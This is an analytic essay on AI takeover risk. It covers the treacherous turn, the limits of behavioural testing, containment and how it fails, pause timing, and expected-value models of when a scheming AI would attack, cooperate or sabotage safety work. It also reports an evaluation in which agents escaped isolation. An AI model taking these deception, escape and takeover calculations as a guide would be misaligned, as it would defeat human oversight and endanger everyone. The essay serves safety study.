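Bostrom argues that testing an AI in confinement, and releasing it only if it behaves well, does not reliably show that it is safe. An AI may cooperate while it is weak and stop once it is strong enough. He calls this change the treacherous turn.

Bostrom introduces this scenario with a story in the eighth chapter of *Superintelligence*. The story also appears in an excerpt titled *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. In the story, AI systems come to operate trains, cars, household robots and military vehicles over the years. Accidents occasionally happen, such as a driverless truck hitting oncoming traffic or a drone firing at civilians. Investigators blame the machines' poor judgement, engineers build smarter ones, and accidents become rarer. People conclude that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is.

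A group of researchers then develops a seed AI and tests it in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the outside world. It behaves well, and they trust it more as its intelligence gradually increases. Anyone who still objects has to argue against a long record of false alarms, a real statistical trend, a powerful industry and excellent test results. The researchers let the AI out, which leads to an existential catastrophe.

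The AI's makers release it in this story, so it does not have to break out. The story also does not need a hard takeoff, because the reassuring record takes years to build up.

The trend that misled everyone was real, because smarter driving systems misjudge the road less often and so crash less. But making a system with harmful aims smarter increases the danger, because it gets better at achieving those aims.

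### What a passed test is worth

A harmless AI behaves well when tested, but an AI with harmful aims also has a reason to behave well if it understands that doing so will get it released. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that an AI is harmless.

Suppose that before any testing there is an 80% chance that a system is safe, a 19% chance that it has a dangerous fault it cannot hide, and a 1% chance that it has a dangerous fault and hides it. A safe system passes every test, as does one that hides its fault, while a system that cannot hide its fault has a 50% chance of passing each test. After ten passes, by Bayes' rule, the chance of an unhidden fault falls to about 0.02%, while the chance of a hidden one rises to 1.2%.

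The tests were well worth doing, because they cut the total risk from 20% to about 1.3%. But another thousand passes would only lower it to 1.2%, and we couldn't tell from any number of passes whether the initial figure of 1% was right.

The AI in this example must plan ahead to hide the danger it poses. It needs goals that extend beyond the test, an understanding that people will decide its future based on how it behaves, and enough consistency to keep up the pretense. A system whose goals concern only its current answer gains nothing by waiting.

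An AI would probably become a skilled deceiver gradually. Once it worked out that it had something to hide, its early attempts might be clumsy enough to catch. This clumsy period could last for months in a ten-year takeoff, giving researchers examples to study, but might be over in an hour in a two-day takeoff. Bostrom doubts that reading an AI's thoughts would solve the problem, since an AI that expected this could hide them too. But hiding thoughts may be much harder than behaving well, especially for a system that has only just discovered a reason to do it.

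### Does the argument prove too much?

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), the legal scholar John Danaher compares Bostrom's reply with an argument in the philosophy of religion. Some atheists argue that a good and all-powerful God would not allow pointless suffering, and that much suffering seems pointless. "Sceptical theists" answer that human minds are too limited to judge, since God may have reasons that people cannot understand. Danaher points out that Bostrom argues in a similar way: even if an AI seems benevolent in every test, we cannot conclude that it is, because it may have plans that its testers cannot detect.

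Danaher sympathizes with worries about AI and wants to strengthen the argument for them, but he can't tell what evidence of safety would satisfy Bostrom. Bostrom raises the treacherous turn against several proposals for controlling an AI and warns against interpreting it too narrowly. He also holds that people should take even improbable threats to humanity's survival seriously. In the numerical example, a remaining risk of 1.2% would be very good for a new medicine but appalling for a machine that might kill everyone. Danaher thinks the comparison could either show that Bostrom's position is absurd or give people another reason to share his concern.

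Nobody can inspect God's reasons, but engineers can read every number in a program, run it repeatedly from the same starting point and change what it has learned about its situation. They do not yet know how to use this access to test an AI's aims reliably, though research could narrow that gap. The argument also applies only to systems capable of long and careful deception, since otherwise it would be a reason to distrust even a pocket calculator.

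### Turns without a wish to survive

Bostrom describes two kinds of treacherous turn that do not depend on the AI pretending to cooperate in order to survive.

In one scenario, the AI expects its makers to replace it with a different design that has similar goals. It may then not care whether they shut it down, because the next system will pursue those goals. It might even malfunction on purpose, so that the engineers who examine it think they have learned something important and trust their next design more. That would make the original AI more likely to achieve its goals. Shutting down a suspicious system and starting again would normally be a sensible precaution, but here it is part of the AI's plan, which could take several generations of machines and many years.

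In the other scenario, the AI does not deceive anyone at first. Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do that only by giving helpful answers, being pleasant and earning money. As it becomes more capable, it does all of this better. Eventually it works out that implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully and reliably. It goes ahead if it already has a decisive strategic advantage, and otherwise it may hide the idea until nobody can stop it.

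This second case is a harder problem for testing, because the AI was not deceiving anyone in the early tests. The results accurately showed what it did with the options it had then, but its options later changed. An inspector who could read its thoughts perfectly during those years would have found no plan to betray anyone. Containment can make this problem worse by removing the options that testers most need to see the AI respond to.

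### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

How much the operators have to contain depends on what they want the AI to do. Chapter 10 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes several types of AI, and three of them are arranged here by how freely they act. Most of the everyday examples come from a reader of *Superintelligence 15*, the reading-group guide to the first part of that chapter. None of the examples is superintelligent.

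| Type | What it does | Limited example |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions | Pocket calculator, search engine |
| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for the next | Industrial robot |
| Sovereign | Acts freely in pursuit of long-range aims | Automated trading system |

An oracle is the easiest to contain, since it is meant to affect the world only through its answers. A genie needs some way of acting. If its operators confine it so tightly that it can do very little, they might as well have built an oracle and asked it for blueprints. A sovereign is meant to act without waiting for permission, so building one largely means giving up containment.

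Bostrom thinks that oracles, genies and sovereigns could each more or less imitate the others, so the choice between them does not limit what the technology can ultimately do. For example, an oracle could explain how to build a sovereign, and someone could order a genie to behave like one.

Bostrom does not think that oracles are clearly the safest and sovereigns clearly the most dangerous. An oracle that works perfectly gives enormous power to whoever asks the questions, who may be a tyrant. A sovereign with good aims could refuse a tyrant's orders, but its makers would have to get those aims right, and a mistake would be much harder to correct than in an oracle.

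Operators could ask a genie to describe what it will do before it does it. Katja Grace, who wrote the guide, argues that because the future is complicated and a description has to be short, the genie must choose what to mention. If it misunderstands what people value, it may leave out the detail that would have horrified them. A preview helps mainly when the AI is unsure whether people would object to something.

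Yudkowsky objected to the idea that an oracle needs no goals, because to answer a hard question a machine has to decide what to find out, which lines of thought to follow and how to improve its methods. People overlook this because answering an easy question feels effortless. His argument shows that an oracle must direct its own thinking, but not that it must have goals beyond answering the question. A chess program, for example, directs its search through millions of positions but has no goals beyond the game.

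This disagreement has become central to the debate about Yudkowsky's later work. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The Argument's review of the book, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, notes that they barely defend the premise that nobody could soon build a machine that is superintelligent at answering questions but has no long-term goals. The reviewer thinks most intelligent disagreement with the book is about this premise, because many people expect a much better version of ChatGPT.

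Even if such a machine is possible, companies may also build AI that acts on its own. The reviewer notes that they already sell such agents and want to offer AI "employees". Grace thinks competition may discourage close supervision here too, as in Sotala's account of a gradual handover.

### How containment ends

A contained AI may escape through a flaw in its confinement or persuade an operator to let it out. Outsiders or disloyal employees may steal a copy and run it without the restrictions. The owners may release the system deliberately because they trust it or want to make money from it. Even if containment holds, a rival may build a superintelligence and not contain it.

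Only escape and persuasion require the contained AI to act to get itself released. Someone who steals the system may know nothing about its aims, and a rival's AI can take over the world while the first is still contained and answering questions. Stronger containment helps prevent escape, but it doesn't stop an owner who decides to release the AI.

The Argument's reviewer thinks that human plans to imprison a superintelligence resemble five-year-olds' plans to trap a parent in a room while the children eat ice cream. The children don't know enough to see what would give them away. Even if security experts designed a perfect system, with one isolated server, a power switch and carefully monitored channels, the reviewer doubts that anyone would stick to it. People all over the world already copy long pieces of AI output and run them unsupervised on their own computers.

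In the comparison with children, the adult is in an ordinary house. An AI on an isolated server has far less to work with, and intelligence can't give it a way out if none exists. The doubt about discipline is more serious because it concerns things people already do, and it grows stronger the longer the containment has to last.

If a project has a 5% chance each year of losing control of its system, the chance that it has done so within n years is:

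1 − 0.95ⁿ

If containment has a 5% chance of failing each year, the chance that it has failed is 14% after three years and 23% after five. If ten projects each contain a superintelligence for five years at the same yearly risk, and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 92%. The 5% is arbitrary, but any constant yearly risk accumulates. Long containment is safe only if the yearly risk is tiny or falls as operators learn, and it becomes harder as more projects reach the same level.

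### When the AI gets out first

Yudkowsky and Soares reverse Bostrom's order of events in the fictional scenario in the middle part of their book. Their AI escapes its developer's control first and becomes superintelligent afterwards, so the developer never has a contained superintelligence to question or study.

A developer has less reason to guard an AI that is not yet superintelligent, and may already have connected it to customers and other computers, which makes it easier for the AI to escape. But once outside, the AI has to survive and grow while people could still defeat it, so it depends on remaining unnoticed or finding people willing to help.

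In this scenario, a project that waits until it reaches superintelligence to tighten its security would be too late. It would have to begin strict confinement earlier, when its systems are just capable enough to escape and keep improving, and nobody knows exactly how capable that is.

An AI that escapes before becoming superintelligent does not need a hard takeoff either. It might take years to get hold of enough computers to improve itself. The Argument's reviewer thinks the weakest part of the book's case is the possibility that a laboratory might stumble into superintelligence overnight. That criticism is relevant to the book's demand for an immediate ban, because a slower rise would give governments more warning. It matters less to the escape story, because the dangerous step there comes before superintelligence.

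### Containment spends the lead

A project that contains its superintelligence gives its rivals time to catch up. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and contains its system for a year. If the follower goes through the same stages six months later, it has its own superintelligence halfway through that year. When the leader releases its system, the follower's is six months old, and the follower may have released it at once.

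Time spent in containment reduces the leader's head start. If the leader is six months ahead but contains its system for twelve months, the follower's system becomes superintelligent six months before the leader releases its own. Five years of containment would use up the longest lead in the six technology races that Bostrom examined.

A hard takeoff does not change the gap between the two projects. If both rise from human level to superintelligence in two days, a follower that reaches human level six months late also reaches superintelligence six months late. The leader's advantage might be overwhelming during those six months, but the leader does not use it while its system is contained. If containment lasts until the follower catches up, even a hard takeoff can end with two or more superintelligences instead of one dominant system.

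The leader could go on improving its system inside the box. After a year it might still have the more capable system, but the follower's superintelligence may be good enough to resist. The leader could also ask its oracle how to hold the follower back. That would protect the lead, but the leader would be acting on the advice of a system it did not yet trust, on the matter that a treacherous AI would have most reason to influence.

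These pressures make a deliberate release more likely. A careful leader may release its superintelligence early because it fears that a careless follower will release one first. Keeping a superintelligence contained for long therefore usually requires a very long lead, an agreement with the followers or some way of stopping them.

### Bostrom's case for a late pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, published twelve years after the book, Bostrom (2026) considers how long such a pause should last and what launch date would be best for people alive now. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because about 170,000 people die every day and a well-designed superintelligence might cure disease and ageing.

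His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have 1,400 with it. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The calculation compares launching now with never launching, so it doesn't cover waiting until the machine is safer.

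Bostrom accounts for waiting by dividing the future into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI (artificial general intelligence, which he does not sharply separate from superintelligence) is ready to deploy. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before full deployment. He expects safety research to go especially well early in Phase 2, because researchers can then study the real system in a restricted environment and use its abilities in their work. In his main examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years and 25% a year for the next year. It then falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year after that.

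The best pause depends on how risky a launch would be today and on how long Phase 1 lasts. For these figures, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes that safety improves by 5% a year during Phase 1 and again in the five-year stretch of Phase 2, that life after a successful launch is twice as good, and that people value future years somewhat less than present ones.

| Risk if launched today | AGI ready now | Ready in 5 years | Ready in 10 years | Ready in 20 years |
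|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No pause | No pause | No pause | No pause |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 1.2 months | No pause |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 9.4 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 11.1 months |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 2.2 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

Many of the pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years because safety progress slows down at those points. If AGI is ready now and the risk is 20%, a pause of 1.3 years lowers the risk to about 10.5%. Another five years would lower it only to about 8%, while people went on dying of other causes. At a starting risk of 80%, the best time to launch in the model is after 6.3 years, when there is still about a one-in-three chance of killing everyone.

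When Bostrom also lets the decision-maker shorten Phase 1, doing so is often the best choice in his model. If AGI would normally take ten years and the risk today is 20%, the best plan is to reach AGI immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. This approach, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", amounts to recommending a period with a contained AGI.

### What the model leaves out

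Bostrom considers the possibility that the world becomes more dangerous during Phase 2, but his calculation treats the contained system as harmless until someone launches it and includes no chance that it escapes. In the example with a 20% risk, waiting a sixth or twelfth month still makes the launch much safer. After 1.3 years, waiting another year lowers the risk by only about half a percentage point. If the yearly chance of a catastrophic containment failure is greater than that reduction, waiting makes survival less likely.

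Bostrom adds safety tests to one version of the model. A system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 30% of the time, so very dangerous systems tend to fail repeatedly. In his first scenario, where AGI is ready now, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. This reasonably models faults that a system cannot hide, but it leaves out the treacherous turn, in which a very dangerous AI passes every test. The benefit of testing may therefore be smaller than in the model.

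In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade others to care about future generations. Bostrom states this restriction openly and leaves the wider question for later, but Häggström still holds him responsible for what he chooses to publish first. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone took such a gamble, and he fears that policymakers will take the results literally.

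The objection is a strong reason not to use the figures as advice. If future generations count, extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone now alive, and even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it reduced the risk. The narrower finding is that a month of safety work may achieve most when the real system is available, and this does not depend on whether future generations count.

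Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later. Development may move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military programmes. If hardware and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI may advance explosively when it ends, so the pause could itself produce a hard takeoff. A pause might also become permanent, or require oppressive enforcement.

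Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leader to pause by itself and use some of its lead for precautions. This needs no new authority, and it ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that the present lead is a few months. A leader six months ahead could take the 3.6-month pause in his table but not the 1.3-year one. For a pause longer than its lead, it would need its competitors to stop as well. He suggests that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest computing centres were idle.

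### Waiting periods in 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced delays or checks of this general kind, though for systems well short of superintelligence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and had stopped the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research more capable ones.

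In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. It also asks for a "safety case", an evidence-backed argument that the model is safe enough. Because it sets no fixed waiting period, this approach is closer to Bostrom's version with tests, in which the decision to launch depends on the results. It works only if the reviewers can refuse approval while competitors are moving ahead.

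Anthropic's 14-day delay applies at a different point in the process. It postpones when a model starts helping to build its successor, so it is relevant to the speed of takeoff as well as to containment. Even at the fastest rate in Bostrom's model, two weeks of safety work would only reduce a 20% risk to about 19%. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project (2026) estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

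Current systems already show parts of what the contained-AI scenarios describe. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a recent Anthropic model usually considered whether it was being tested. This makes its good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere, but does not show that it would behave worse or has harmful aims. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, so the incident shows a failure of containment but not a treacherous turn or an attempt to take over.

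## Takeover with superiority in only some fields

In the routes described so far, an AI becomes superintelligent before it takes over, whether the rise lasts days or years. But superintelligence means outdoing people in virtually every domain, and taking over the world may not require that much. An AI could be mediocre at most things and still be dangerous if it were very good at one kind of attack that nobody could defend against.

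Kaj Sotala, in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016), argued that a hard takeoff would be sufficient for quickly gaining a decisive advantage, but not necessary. A hard takeoff makes the AI so superior in every respect that it doesn't matter which ability wins the struggle. Without one, we have to ask which abilities the AI needs and how far each must exceed the defences against it.

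In Sotala's illustration, an AI becomes better at attacking in one field, such as biological warfare, than the world is at defending, and it has moderate skill in logistics and production. After its attack causes human society to break down, the AI builds up its own infrastructure using factories it bought legally and facilities that people have abandoned. The AI might have taken decades to reach this level, and its advantage over the defenders could be small, so it matters much less whether self-improvement soon hits diminishing returns.

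Sotala later called such abilities "crucial capabilities" in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), and gave social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare as examples. An AI needs to be superior only in the dimensions of intelligence that would let it take over, which answers the critics' objection that superintelligence is a confused notion because intelligence has many dimensions.

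### What moves the threshold

How good the AI has to be depends first on the balance between attack and defence. Sotala quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who thinks attackers usually benefit from a new technology before defenders do, because they adapt faster and ignore bureaucracy and laws. Schneier adds that society has mostly won anyway, because attackers could not do enough damage to destroy it. Sotala also borrows Schneier's point that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while defenders have to succeed every time.

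This last point applies more to causing harm than to taking control. To take over, the AI must carry out the attack, survive the response, keep its computers running and overcome the survivors. If each step has a 70% chance of working, the whole plan has a 24% chance. Defenders can prevent the takeover by stopping any one step, though millions may die before they do.

Experts disagree about whether AI will favour attackers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite analysts who expect it to, for instance by helping people invent biological weapons. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who is less worried and thinks some countermeasures would be hard even for a superintelligence to overcome. Whoever is right, defenders can raise the threshold for a takeover without knowing anything about AI. Better hospitals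 and more secure computers could stop a system with a narrow lead in one field, even though they might be useless against a superintelligence.

If the AI needs electricity from power stations that people run, killing those people would destroy it too, unless it can replace them. People also mine the raw materials, maintain the grid and repair the machines that make computer chips. To replace them all, the AI would need robots and a "moderate" skill in logistics that includes adequate ability in dozens of trades.

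A reader of Sotala's essay pointed out that this obstacle shrinks as industry becomes more automated, which also gives an AI more systems to attack. A slow takeoff leaves more time for industry to automate, but also for defenders to prepare.

Attacks also differ in how selectively they do harm. A disease, unlike a gun, can spread back to the country that released it, which is one reason states avoid biological weapons. An AI has no body to infect, so this risk might not deter it. But it shares the power supply and much of the economy with its opponents, so it would have reason to avoid attacks that damaged those. The more precisely it could harm its opponents, the sooner an attack would be worthwhile.

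The AI's goals affect the threshold too. An AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi loses nothing by destroying civilisation, provided it can keep calculating. An AI whose goal is the happiness of people now alive cannot use most weapons, and would need subtler methods that probably demand more skill. But if its goal is human happiness in general, it might kill everyone and create larger numbers of happy people in simulations.

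### Major strategic advantage

An AI that attacks, kills a large part of humanity and is itself destroyed does not have a decisive strategic advantage, because it cannot dominate the world, but it still causes a catastrophe. To cover such cases, Sotala introduced the term "major strategic advantage" in a 2018 book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*. An AI has this weaker kind of advantage if its technology and other strengths make it a catastrophic risk to humanity, which Sotala defines as one that could do serious harm worldwide and kill at least ten million people.

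The chapter, later published in Polish as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (2024), argues that people can already cause harm on this scale without superhuman ability. The United States and Russia have enough nuclear weapons to kill a large part of humanity. In 2017 the WannaCry computer worm infected more than 230,000 machines in over 150 countries and disrupted health care. Sotala argues that the values of people in key positions have done more to prevent worse harm than any lack of ability has.

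Some of the examples are weaker than others. A president can start a nuclear war because of the office, not because of any special skill, and an AI would first have to gain control of the weapons or of someone who controls them. According to the chapter, no cyberattack was known at the time to have directly caused a death, so WannaCry is weak evidence that hacking alone could kill ten million people.

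Sotala thinks an AI is much more likely to gain a major advantage than a decisive one. A major advantage must be at least as likely, since any AI able to dominate the world could also cause catastrophic harm. The difference in likelihood depends largely on the steps after the attack, such as surviving retaliation and rebuilding.

An AI with only a major advantage could use threats to obtain resources or concessions. Threats would be more attractive if nobody could trace the AI, if it had allies, or if it controlled an organisation that others could not attack without enormous damage to bystanders. It might also expect to escape retaliation if stronger AI systems were already attacking and were more urgent targets.

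A failed takeover could make a later one easier. Sotala uses the term "global turbulence" for a period when institutions are under strain and long-term planning becomes difficult. If another AI project went wrong during such a period, it might meet less resistance. But an attack that killed millions might instead persuade governments to stop projects they had previously tolerated.

### Why an AI might act before it is ready

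An AI that expects to become much stronger seems to have every reason to wait. Sotala replies that waiting has risks of its own, since the AI's makers may replace it or a rival system may act first. The chapter uses a rule from Carl Shulman's *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010). If P is the AI's estimate of its chance of success and U is the value it places on each outcome, it attacks when:

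P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation)

Shulman concludes that an AI that is unsure of winning is less dangerous, both because it may fail and because it has less reason to try. This is not reassuring if the AI expects to gain almost nothing by cooperating.

Suppose an AI values success at 1 and every other outcome at 0. If it attacks now, it has a 10% chance of success. Waiting would raise that to 60%, but the AI has only a 10% chance of lasting that long without being replaced. Waiting is therefore worth 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, while attacking now is worth 0.1. The AI attacks, even though it expects a 90% chance of failure. It would wait only if its chance of avoiding replacement were more than one in six.

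Now suppose the AI gets something it values, worth c, if it cooperates until its makers retire it, and loses this if it attacks and fails. Cooperating for good is worth c. Waiting, and attacking only if it is still in use when it is stronger, is worth 0.06 + 0.9c. The best choice depends on c:

| Value of cooperation (c) | Best choice for the AI |
|---|---|
| Below 0.044 | Attack now |
| Between 0.044 and 0.6 | Cooperate for now, and attack later if still in use |
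| Above 0.6 | Cooperate for good |

An offer worth only 5% of a successful takeover prevents the immediate attack. It lowers the chance that the AI ever attacks from 100% to 10%, and the chance that it takes over from 10% to 6%. The AI could still make a treacherous turn, and preventing that takes an offer worth more than 60% of a successful takeover. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also argues, without numbers, that an AI that expects to be replaced may act without being sure of its plan, and that a deal with such an AI would probably last only until it was able to take over.

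Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) proposes making such offers to systems with less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. A company would donate money to a foundation, which would spend it on harmless projects the AI cared about. In return, the AI would reveal its real aims, report security flaws and stop sabotaging safety research. The AI would have to trust people to keep their side of the bargain, and it would give up its main bargaining chip by revealing its aims before anyone had paid.

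*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) uses theories of why countries go to war to analyze conflict between humans and AI. Goldstein argues that an AI's promise to remain peaceful is hard to trust if its power may suddenly increase. He also expects each side to misjudge the other, partly because AI capabilities are difficult to measure. An AI with a 1% chance of winning might attack because it believed its chance was 10%.

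The example also assumes that replacement is worth nothing to the AI. If the replacement might share its goals, as in one of Bostrom's treacherous turns, helping it could be better than attacking. Suppose the next system's attempt would have a 60% chance of success. In the version of the example with no reward for cooperation, waiting is then the better choice if there is more than about a 7% chance that the next system shares the AI's goals and makes an attempt. Redwood Research describes an AI in this position that never tries to take over and instead quietly weakens its company's safety work. In that scenario, a more capable successor later takes over.

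Redwood Research suggests that developers could change the training between generations so that successive systems are less likely to share the same harmful goals. This would make it harder for one AI to rely on the next. However, an AI that could not rely on its successor would have a stronger motive to act before it was replaced.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that receives a fixed reward at every time step until people shut it down. The AI values each step's reward 1% less than the previous one's. If the chance of shutdown is 1% per step, cooperation is worth about 50 times the reward from one step, while a takeover is worth 99 times that reward, minus whatever the AI loses by attempting it. Saklakov concludes that such an AI has a strong incentive to confront its makers.

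But the model assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt meant immediate shutdown, the AI would need about a 51% chance of success before it preferred to attack, even if attacking had no other downside. With a 10% chance of shutdown per step, it would need only about 9%. Frequent replacement can therefore make an AI accept odds it would otherwise refuse.

These calculations apply only to an AI that plans ahead and cares about what happens after its makers retire it. Desperate early attempts also seem likely mainly in slower takeoffs, where developers may spend several years building many generations of AI that could cause a catastrophe but are unlikely to take over. In a hard takeoff, a system might pass through that stage within hours and have little reason to gamble when it would soon be much stronger.

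### Sotala's list of routes

Sotala's 2018 summary classifies the scenarios using five questions. Many of the answers can be combined, so the summary covers far more than the familiar scenario in which an AI becomes superintelligent, escapes and conquers the world.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| How large is the AI's advantage? | Decisive or major |
| How capable is it when it stops cooperating? | Anywhere from very low to very high |
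| Where does its power come from? | One AI's takeoff, through spare hardware, faster machines or better designs; a collective takeoff of many AIs; crucial capabilities; a gradual shift of power |
| How does it become free to act? | It escapes, people release it, or it stays confined while people follow its advice |
| How many AIs are there? | One or several |

One of the four scenarios that Sotala builds from this list ends with a single dominant system and does not require a hard takeoff. Google starts following the advice of an AI that is good at business strategy. As the company grows more powerful, the AI nudges it into increasingly questionable decisions. Hard-to-understand code subtly sabotages other developers' AI projects until Google dominates the world, with the AI still officially an adviser.

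In another scenario, "the wars of the desperate AIs", many AIs make the early-attempt calculation. Many developers build systems that are not very capable, and each system suspects that a stronger rival will soon appear, so several attack despite poor odds. People contain them all, but only after the attacks have done catastrophic damage.

Sotala calls the routes "disjunctive", meaning that any one of them could lead to disaster, so blocking one leaves the others open. This is a good reply to critics who dismiss the whole danger because they find a weak step in the standard story. But the risks of the routes can't just be added together, because nearly all of them require the AI to have harmful aims. The chapter covers what an AI could do and mostly leaves aside whether it would have such aims. If a particular system has a 10% chance of having them, the chance that it deliberately takes over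 cannot exceed 10%, however many routes are open to it.

### The Spanish and Portuguese conquests

In *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo argues from history that a limited advantage can be enough for a takeover. Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro ambushed and captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa, who had an army of about 40,000 nearby. Pizarro collected a huge ransom and had Atahualpa executed in 1533. The third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who usually had about a thousand European soldiers and had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513.

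Kokotajlo thinks better weapons explain only part of this. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. The Spaniards were also better at judging whom to befriend and when they could break their word, perhaps because they had learned from earlier conquests. An AI with a similar advantage in strategy and diplomacy might not need revolutionary weapons. Some readers thought Kokotajlo underrated the technology, especially horses, which let small groups of riders scatter thousands of foot soldiers.

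Disease is a more serious objection. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* describes how smallpox swept through the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, in 1521, and says it mattered as much to the victory as military resources and strategy. Kokotajlo replied that even losing 90% of its population would reduce an empire's strength by only about 90%. If the empire began 10,000 times stronger than the invaders, it would still be 1,000 times stronger. His critics answered that a society that loses 90% of its people also loses its chain of command and can barely function. If its strength fell by 99.9%, it would be only ten times stronger than the invaders, and the Spanish victory would be much less surprising.

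Neither figure describes the empires when they fell, because population losses that large built up over decades. But an epidemic during a siege can do military damage far out of proportion to the number of deaths. The Aztec case is therefore better evidence of what a small force can do against a society in crisis than against a healthy one.

The Spaniards also had a great deal of local help, so their victories were less one-sided than they look if we count only the Europeans. According to Christianity Today's *Hernando Cortés*, Cortés retook Tenochtitlán in 1521 with new Indian allies after a three-month siege. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* lists divisions within both empires among the reasons they fell, and says Pizarro's men formed alliances on their way to the Inca capital, Cuzco.

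Having human allies makes the logistics of a takeover easier for an AI. Cortés and Pizarro did not have to replace the local farmers and builders, because they took over societies that still had them. An AI that gained power through human supporters could likewise leave people running the power stations, so it would need much less logistical ability than Sotala's illustration requires. It would instead need enough political skill to keep those supporters loyal, or at least obedient.

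The objection about disease does not apply to Afonso's campaign, which is also the closest example of superiority in a single field. Portugal's advantage was mainly at sea, and its land weapons were not far ahead of its enemies'. Afonso used the naval advantage to take ports and disrupt trade, but he did not conquer the large states inland. He also had more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro. His success suggests that superiority in one field gives control over whatever depends on that field, which may be far less than everything.

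Such an advantage could also shrink over time. Later Inca forces, more used to horses, did better against the Spaniards in open battle, though by then they had lost most of their empire. Japan faced much stronger Western navies in the 1850s but avoided conquest and modernised its economy and armed forces over the following decades. A society that survives the first encounter can study and copy its opponent's methods, so an AI with a lead in only some fields would have to win quickly or keep finding new ways to attack.

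## How one system could emerge from a world of many

In the routes described so far, one system gets ahead of the others and takes control. But several superintelligent systems might arrive at about the same time, with different owners or aims. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) contrasts a future in which one AI controls everything with one in which many coexist in a roughly stable balance. In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that such a balance might not last. A second technological leap could put one power ahead, an organisation staffed by copies of a single mind could outgrow its rivals, or the rivals could unite by treaty.

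People might not fare well while the balance lasted. Bostrom compares human workers with horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s, after cars and tractors replaced them. Unlike horses, people own capital, which has long earned about 30% of the world's income. If machines did all the work, capital would earn nearly all of a far larger total, and its human owners could become extremely rich if they kept their property. If the AI systems took it, people would lose control of the world before any single system gained it.

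### A second transition

Suppose two projects become superintelligent three days apart, and neither can dominate the other. Their research runs a thousand times as fast as human research, so the three-day gap equals about eight years of human research. The leader starts work on a breakthrough that would take human researchers five years. It finishes in less than two days and has the result to itself for the next three days. In Bostrom's example, the first superintelligences are emulated human brains, and the breakthrough is a self-improving AI that outclasses them.

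This works only if copying has not sped up as much as research. If human spies would have needed a month to steal the breakthrough, spies working a thousand times faster would need 43 minutes. Bostrom acknowledges that faster copying could cancel the leader's advantage. The second transition also has to be fast relative to other changes at the time, which is harder when the world is already changing quickly.

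The breakthrough must also require very little construction. If one of the five years goes to construction and testing that nobody can speed up, the leader needs slightly more than a year, and the follower still finishes three days later. Three days might be enough to use a weapon that works immediately, but the rival would have had a year to notice the project and prepare. A better AI design that runs on existing computers is therefore more likely to upset the balance than a new kind of weapon.

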